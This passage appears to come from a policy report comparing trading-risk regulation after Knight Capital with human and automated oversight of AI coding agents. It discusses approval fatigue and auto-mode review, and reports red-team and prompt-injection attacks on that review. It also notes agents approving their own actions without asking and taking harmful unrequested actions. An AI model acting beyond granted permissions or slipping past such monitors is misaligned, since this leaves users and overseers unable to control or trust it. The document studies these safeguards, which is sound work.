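Participants at every level of the industry also wanted regulators to set best practices and monitor compliance. Firms would want this if they preferred to be careful but feared losing business to less careful competitors, as in the prisoner's dilemma between the two retailers. They might also have wanted to know what regulators expected.

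### One rule for every broker

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires a broker to run certain checks before an order reaches the market. The broker's systems must be able to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is unreasonable or the order repeats an earlier one;
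- orders that would break trading rules that apply before an order is placed, or that the broker or customer has no permission to make.

The broker must also restrict access to authorised people and report each trade to its surveillance staff immediately. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

With limited exceptions, brokers must keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they ran their own checks, but a customer competing on speed has a reason to skip them. The SEC calculated that a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

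The rule also makes it harder for a broker to gain speed by skipping checks. Suppose two brokers have equally fast customers and a check takes 10 microseconds. If only one broker runs the check, its customer loses every close race to the other's, but if both run it, each customer wins as often as if neither broker had. A broker that secretly skips the check still gains 10 microseconds, so the rule depends on enforcement. Brokers can also compete to make their checks faster, and perhaps weaker, because the rule requires only that controls be "reasonably designed".

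Several firms objected to the cost. One estimated that building the systems would cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC put the average initial technology cost at $51,000 per broker because it believed most brokers already had much of what they needed. Others warned that slower orders would drive small traders out and make shares harder to buy and sell. The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt small brokers and reduce trading, but judged that the protection outweighed these drawbacks and the expense.

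*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened after the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The new checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. But shares became easier to trade, because market makers had more time to update their prices. In the index fund example, if the market maker won half the races instead of one in six, its average loss would fall from $42 to $25, and it could offer better prices. The study found that the whole benefit went to the investors who traded with market makers, through lower trading costs. It did not measure how many runaway programs the rule prevented.

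Budish and his co-authors proposed a different remedy, which would make speed less valuable. An exchange would collect orders and fill them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second. A 10-microsecond check would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before the deadline, or about one time in 10,000. A possible equivalent in retail would be for card companies to release all refunds overnight. A retailer would then gain little by approving refunds in seconds instead of hours, and it could keep its clerk without losing customers.

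### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order software. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

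The problem began with a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The program split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once they had filled the original. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares to another part of the system, and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for the New York Stock Exchange to launch a new trading programme. Knight's engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

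On the morning of August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind as trading increased. While the system was still running, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

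In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion.

The SEC identified several points at which an ordinary control could have prevented or limited the damage:

| What happened | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|
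| Power Peg lost its ability to stop | A requirement to retest old code after changing it |
| A technician missed one server | A second person to check the installation |
| Staff ignored 97 error messages | A system that treated the messages as alerts |
| Orders continued after customers had what they wanted | A comparison of orders leaving the system with those entering it |
| The position passed its limit | An automatic stop linked to the firm's capital |
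| Staff made the problem worse | Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system |

Knight had people watching, but they couldn't understand the problem quickly enough to stop it. The Chicago Fed listed controls that might have contained the loss, such as a cap on the number of orders, a limit on losses and a "kill switch" to halt trading. None of these requires anyone to find the bug first, and neither does a daily cap on a refund agent's payments.

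The market access rule was already in force, most of it since July 14, 2011, and the part on capital limits since November 30 of that year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm's controls met the requirements, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the order software failed. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error in the certificate. The chemical industry's auditors had likewise certified procedures rather than results.

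Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

Competition may have played only an indirect part in the failure. The SEC did not find that Knight had dropped a check to save microseconds. Knight may have been in a hurry, because the SEC approved the exchange's new programme on July 3, less than a month before the launch. But the firm had left a broken program on its servers since 2005, which haste that summer can't explain.

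The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. Three of Knight's customers, the online brokerages TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, had already reacted by temporarily halting orders to the firm. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

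### After Knight

Later cases show that controls don't guarantee protection. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $7 million to settle charges under the same rule, after its software sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders in less than an hour in August 2013. Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million in 2016 because its controls failed to prevent a series of sudden price swings. It had set some limits too high to be useful, allowing orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded about 79,000 a day.

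Large errors have also occurred under other countries' rules. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader overrode a pop-up warning, much as users with approval fatigue click through an agent's requests. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the trader cancelled most of the rest, but only after $1.4 billion of shares had sold. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

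These cases can't show how common weak controls are, because regulators mostly hear about the ones that fail. There is better evidence that brokers adopted the basic checks. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says on its *Market Access* page that the rule effectively prohibited naked access. The delays that Chakrabarty and colleagues found also suggest that many brokers started checking orders. Checking orders therefore seems to have become routine, but it is less clear that brokers routinely set limits low enough to catch an error.

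### How AI agents differ

A rule like this would be harder to apply to AI agents. The SEC could cover every order on American stock exchanges by regulating about 1,375 brokers and trading-platform operators. No single regulator has that reach over retailers that use refund agents. Card companies could act as a gateway for payments, but coding agents that delete files and hiring screens that reject applicants don't have to go through a similar intermediary.

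Trading errors are also easier to define and measure than a refund agent's wrongful refusals. Software can compare an order with the current market price before sending it, and a firm can usually calculate its loss the same day.

Speed also matters more in trading than in refunds. Even a 10-microsecond automated check can cost a firm money in a trading race. A refund customer is unlikely to notice a two-second check by a program but may well notice a two-day wait for a clerk, so competition gives retailers a stronger reason to remove the clerk than the program. The Chicago Fed's evidence that traders cut automated checks for speed may apply mainly to the few agents that compete at similar speeds.

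Knight also bore most of the financial harm itself. Its orders moved share prices, which helped some other traders and hurt others. Bearing the loss should have made Knight careful, as in the retailers' game, but it failed to install basic controls, apparently because it had not considered that its order software could fail this way. Making firms pay for their mistakes may not be enough when the worst mistakes are rare. A retailer that has never suffered a large fraud could underestimate the risk just as badly.

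## How much autonomy users actually grant

The SEC could reconstruct the orders that Knight's software sent, but no regulator keeps similar records of what people let AI agents do alone. Companies that build agents can see how their customers use them, and have published the most detail about coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How long an agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) divides Claude Code's work into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

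Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it can change with the model's speed or the task's difficulty while the user's permissions stay the same. A refund agent that pays 100 claims in a minute without a clerk has more autonomy than one that spends an hour drafting refunds for a clerk to approve, even though the first agent's turn is much shorter.

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this may have contributed to the decline in the longest turns. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If new users can shorten the longest turns without anyone tightening permissions, a more experienced user base could lengthen them even if users at each level of experience allow the same things as before.

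Two other datasets offer a partial check. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from client companies up to late April 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford project, includes almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs.

| Source | Whose turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users of Claude Code | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the January peak |
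| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users at client companies | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source programmers using Claude Code | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

Jellyfish counts every turn as at least one minute long, so its median shows only that most turns were short. Jellyfish also counts idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests to finish.

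The longest turns in Anthropic's data grew smoothly, without jumps when it released new models, so the company concluded that better models could not be the only cause. In Jellyfish's data, by contrast, the longest turns with Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes as people first tried it, then settled near 90. New models may therefore affect turn length more than Anthropic's data suggested, either because they can do more or because people test them on bigger tasks.

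### What changes with experience

Permission settings are more direct evidence of what users allow. In the February study, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times chose full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users learning how to change the setting.

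The people who keep using an agent may also differ from those who give it up. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always choose auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The records also can't show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns.

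Baumann and colleagues found lower interruption rates in Claude Code, between 3.5% and 5.2% depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, with no clear change over time. Users more often objected after the agent had finished, on roughly 46% of prompts. At that point they can still have bad code rewritten, but they can't recall an email or restore a deleted database.

### A million actions by other companies' agents

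Anthropic's February study also covered agents that other companies had built on its models. It examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, and used Claude to classify them. Of these calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. But the figure would miss any later review by a customer's staff in a system that Anthropic can't see.

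Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones. The difference may reflect the length of the task as much as trust in the agent, because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The sample provides little evidence about refund agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, while customer service and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. For example, a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times, while a refund agent that makes one large payment counts once.

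### Approving nearly everything

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cites an earlier figure of 93%. Users could approve this many prompts and still be paying attention. If 970 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Participants in the study were more willing to grant requests that seemed limited and low-risk, and one described paying much closer attention when the agent wanted to write something.

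But inattention is probably part of the explanation, since most of the 1,053 paid testers in an experiment by Anthropic approved a clearly dangerous command. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, however, which suggests that they examine one large decision more closely than dozens of small ones.

Many users had also reduced how often the agent asked for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, Claude Code's version of auto-approve. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

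Most of these rules seem broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so broad standing permission could cover from about 24% to 48% of active users.

The August figure, that a quarter of sessions began in bypass mode, can't be compared with the February figures to show a trend. The February study sorted users by experience, while the August figure covers all users and is based only on how each session started.

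OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users of OpenAI's agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with "python".

### How the default changed

Claude Code originally required approval by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic replaced this default in stages with auto mode, its automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the first two dates, and the company's August announcement, updated on October 22, gives the rest.

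| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Team customers can try auto mode in a research preview |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans |
| Late October | Planned start as the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| No date given | Default for enterprise customers |

In August, Anthropic planned to extend the default within "the coming month" to enterprise customers and to companies that use its models through the API or cloud providers. On October 22 it was still telling enterprise administrators that they would get an email before the change. Administrators can turn it on themselves without waiting. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had already made it the default for all 550 employees.

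According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Removing most approval prompts would lengthen those stretches even if users trusted the agent no more than before. The new default, auto mode, also tightened permissions for some users. It sets aside the broadest standing permissions, so if a user once let the agent run any Python program, a second program now checks those commands. Users who switch from bypass mode also gain a check, but for those who used to approve each command, auto mode removes human review.

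The change was similar at OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its automated review with 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, a restricted area where it may act freely. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. The reviewing program allowed 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask a person about the other three. By April 2026, automated review mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed within OpenAI.

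Some deployers grant less autonomy for actions with larger consequences. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Garner Health's platform manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Vorwerck chose these companies to promote the feature, so the examples can't show how common such limits are.

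*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific-computing platform with similar limits. Its agents can edit files in a user's project without asking, but they need approval to submit any computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They also need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because an agent could otherwise alter its own permissions.

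Users may still have less control than a default setting suggests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that ChatGPT required approval for every action its permission policies covered. Claude and Codex also asked users by default but appeared to approve some actions automatically. When the researchers asked Claude why it had acted without asking, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

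### Handing over larger tasks

OpenAI has published more about the work people delegate to Codex than about the permissions they set. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long each requested task would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. For tasks of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

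A model made these estimates from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the results directional rather than exact. The measure also rises when people simply use Codex more. If one request in 1,000 is for an eight-hour task, a person who makes 21 requests a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one, while a person who makes 300 has about a 26% chance.

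Most people had not handed over large parts of their work to agents. In the four weeks before June 11, 2026, 17.3% of active users with organisational accounts and fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the final week, while 28.6% of those inside the company ran five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and work for the company that makes the product, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that these staff don't represent typical organisations.

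Other measures of delegation give mixed results. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the final code grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. A programmer could still have approved every edit in those sessions.

Use of Claude beyond coding shows no such rise. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, meaning that people delegated tasks instead of working through them with the model. The figure for its chat service was about 50%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use increased slightly in both the API and the chat service between November and February. In the chat service it rose from 52% to 53% of conversations, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The same article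 reports a sharp fall in automation in the API data, but attributes it to a shift in how workflows were classified.

### Whether agents could handle more

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly, which it takes as a sign that users were catching up with what existing models could already do. It also cites data from its own staff, where Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

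METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledges that these two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need to do the task, while the length of a turn is the time the agent runs. If an agent can do five hours of human work in half an hour, a 30-minute turn may already use all of its ability. Mistakes in METR's tests also have no real-world consequences, whereas a retailer could not use a refund agent that was wrong half the time. The staff data show that people intervened less as results improved, but not what would have happened if they had intervened even less.

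The claim also suits Anthropic, which sells agents and, in the same study, advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action. Its data cover only its own users, and it relies on its own model to classify much of what they do. The outside datasets support its finding that most turns are short, but they don't measure how much more autonomy the agents could safely have.

### Whether a norm is spreading

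To find evidence that the autonomy norm is changing, researchers would need to compare users at different dates who have the same experience, model and default settings. No published figure makes this comparison. The growth in standing rules comes closest, because users wrote those rules themselves. But a rule written in March still counts in June, so the share can grow as people spend longer with the product, even if each new group of users behaves like the last.

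The records also don't show why people loosened their settings. Staff at Anthropic's customers and at OpenAI adopted similar shortcuts with different agents, which could mean that programmers copy one another or that frequent prompts annoy everyone. The accounts of Gusto's and Nuro's decisions don't mention rivals. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks altogether. Nuro's engineers also disliked the prompts, but the company considered letting them skip permissions too dangerous for security and legal reasons.

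The clearest case of a practice spreading comes from inside OpenAI. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text that staff generated with OpenAI's tools rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. Johnston and colleagues note that the company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex at the time. An employer's campaign can change habits quickly without any competitor to imitate, though these figures don't measure what staff let the agent do without approval.

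## Whether removing human approval makes agents less safe

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, users who had been approving each command no longer had to look at most of them. Whether this reduced safety depends on how many dangerous commands those users caught and how many the reviewing program catches instead. Anthropic published a comparison of the two in August 2026, a week before the change.

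### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the prompt's text had changed.

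The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they would have caught few of its mistakes.

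Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the testers' drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

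The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also covered only clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show how people and the program compare when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two databases is still in use. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it.

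Anthropic also did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, cites earlier Anthropic figures from real use. In those figures, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

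An agent that doesn't wait for approval can also do more in a day, which gives it more chances to do harm. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. If those rates held in real work, an agent under automated review would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one under human review for the same number to get through.

### Harm in real sessions

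Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent took a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

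This evidence comes from real work but is weaker than the experiment's. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the risks of their projects. The grades also came from a model and may not have reflected what a user wanted.

The flagging is a bigger problem. Suppose the safety systems flagged 300 of 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 1,000 of 10,000 under auto mode. At the reported rates, about 19 sessions would have been harmful under manual approval and 24 under auto mode, so auto mode would have done worse overall despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

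### What other research finds about human checks

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists had documented weaknesses in how people check automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of this and found that people monitored automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and practice alone didn't fix it. People also tended to follow faulty automated advice or miss problems the automation didn't flag, and training or instructions didn't prevent this.

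Programmers often have other work to do while they supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less carefully.

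The survey also bears on the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, but they give little reason to think that higher stakes are enough to make people read the prompts.

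Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's finished work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to judge whether they are catching errors.

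In the same experiment, participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. This suggests that reviewers may not stay alert for long after an obvious failure, though the second result comes from only six people.

People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these 7, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language,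 and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had reason to keep looking. Some of the actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed.

In a second group in Yan's study, a program allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the program had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three that the task required. Participants in a third group set their own standing rules and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they told the assistant to ask them and then said yes.

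Better approval prompts can also help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. One unsafe request was to send an approved recipient a file built from data that the user had said not to send out. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, while those who also saw the user's original instructions, the file's history and a sentence on what the action would do approved 24.2%. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

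The better prompt took a median of 33 seconds to answer, instead of 16. At 100 prompts a day, that would be 55 minutes instead of 27, a delay that a firm with faster rivals might not accept. More information also doesn't always improve judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a redesigned display helped 12 people find an agent's errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they paid less attention to the rest of the page.

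*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight is mostly theory and experiments on artificial checking tasks. The rates above therefore can't be applied directly to a particular office. The share of dangerous or unwanted actions caught ranges from about 5% to 76%, and the low end comes from conditions that resemble everyday coding, with many prompts and few real dangers.

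### Three ways to drop an approval

When a firm stops requiring human approval, safety may barely change because the check did little, improve because a better check replaced it, or decline because the check worked. A count of approvals does not distinguish these cases.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions a year and each would cost $1,000. The figures in the table are invented, except for the catch rates of 14% and 89%, which are close to those of Anthropic's testers and auto mode.

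| Change | Caught before | Caught after | Effect on yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a check that did little | 14 | 0 | Up $14,000 |
| Replacing it with a better one | 14 | 89 | Down $75,000 |
| Dropping a check that worked | 95 | 0 | Up $95,000 |

Even a check that stops few actions has some value, and those few could be the costliest. If a program that caught 89 of the 100 replaced a person who caught 95, losses would rise by $6,000.

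Moving from manual approval to auto mode probably gave Claude Code users a better check if they had approved prompts without reading them, but those who had read every command closely may have lost an effective one. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Such changes are few enough for a person to examine properly.

The refund clerk could fall into any of these cases. A clerk who approves 1,000 small refunds a week probably catches little. One who phones the customer before each of the week's five largest refunds may catch most of the fraud among them, and a retailer that drops those calls to match a faster rival has lowered its standard. The retailer could find out which case applies by adding known bad claims to the clerk's queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and counting how many the clerk stops.

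Records of past failures are less helpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on auto-approve, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect of the command clear. But nobody knows how many of those 80 failures a person would have stopped, or how many auto-approved sessions went well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work because some mistakes are irreversible, reviewing the results afterwards doesn't reliably reveal errors, and developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. These are good reasons to check an agent's actions beforehand, but they don't settle whether a person or a program should do the checking. A person who approves nearly everything isn't providing the supervision the paper calls for.

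### What automated review misses

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agent security, responded to Anthropic's announcement on August 8, 2026. He agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page.

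Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack the newest Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Auto mode may also have contributed little to the result, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same generation of models with no additional safeguards, which would be less than one success in 720 attempts. The test is therefore better evidence of the models' own resistance to attack than of the effectiveness of the program that reviews their commands. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed an outside researcher's report of an attack that succeeds despite automated review.

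Willison would rather run agents so that they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm. That protection doesn't depend on a person or program recognising a bad command. Anthropic already offers a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, and describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability.

### When everyone relies on the same check

Human reviewers differ in the mistakes they make. In Yan's study, 34 people were asked to approve each action. Of these, 12 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 22 refused. The program made the same decision about each action for everyone in its group.

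Suppose thieves try the same trick on 1,000 retailers. If each retailer has a clerk with a 14% chance of spotting it, about 860 lose money. If they all use one program that catches 89% of tricks, the average falls to 110 victims per trick, but each trick the program misses works on all 1,000 retailers. A thief can also buy the program, test tricks in private until one works, then use that trick on every retailer. No published study measures how large this risk is for AI agents.

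One shared program is easier to fix than the habits of 1,000 clerks. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks attacking auto mode for Anthropic, which then strengthened it. The proportion of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had held back. One update can bring such an improvement to every user, but an error in an update would also reach them all.

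A retailer can protect itself with a second check that works differently, such as a daily cap on refunds or a limit on which accounts the agent can pay. Either would reduce the loss even if the program and the clerk both missed the fraud. But each firm has to set and maintain such limits, while using the supplier's default takes no effort. If competition pushes retailers to skip that work, many may end up relying on the same program with no second check.

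## Whether giving agents more autonomy pays

A retailer under pressure from rivals will skip a check only if it expects to gain from it. In the earlier game, dropping the clerk gained the retailer 10, with 4 from saved wages and 6 from profit on customers who would otherwise go to a faster rival. Most research on the value of AI can't replace these invented figures with real ones, because it compares people who use AI with people who don't. Using AI could pay even if giving it more autonomy did not. For example, a retailer could save a lot by having an agent draft refunds for the clerk, but save little more by letting the agent pay them on its own, and win no customers either way.

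### Trials that compare AI with no AI

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers could use AI on randomly chosen tasks but not on others. Fortune reports that 16 programmers took part. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer tools have replaced the ones they used.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals run from a sizeable saving to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

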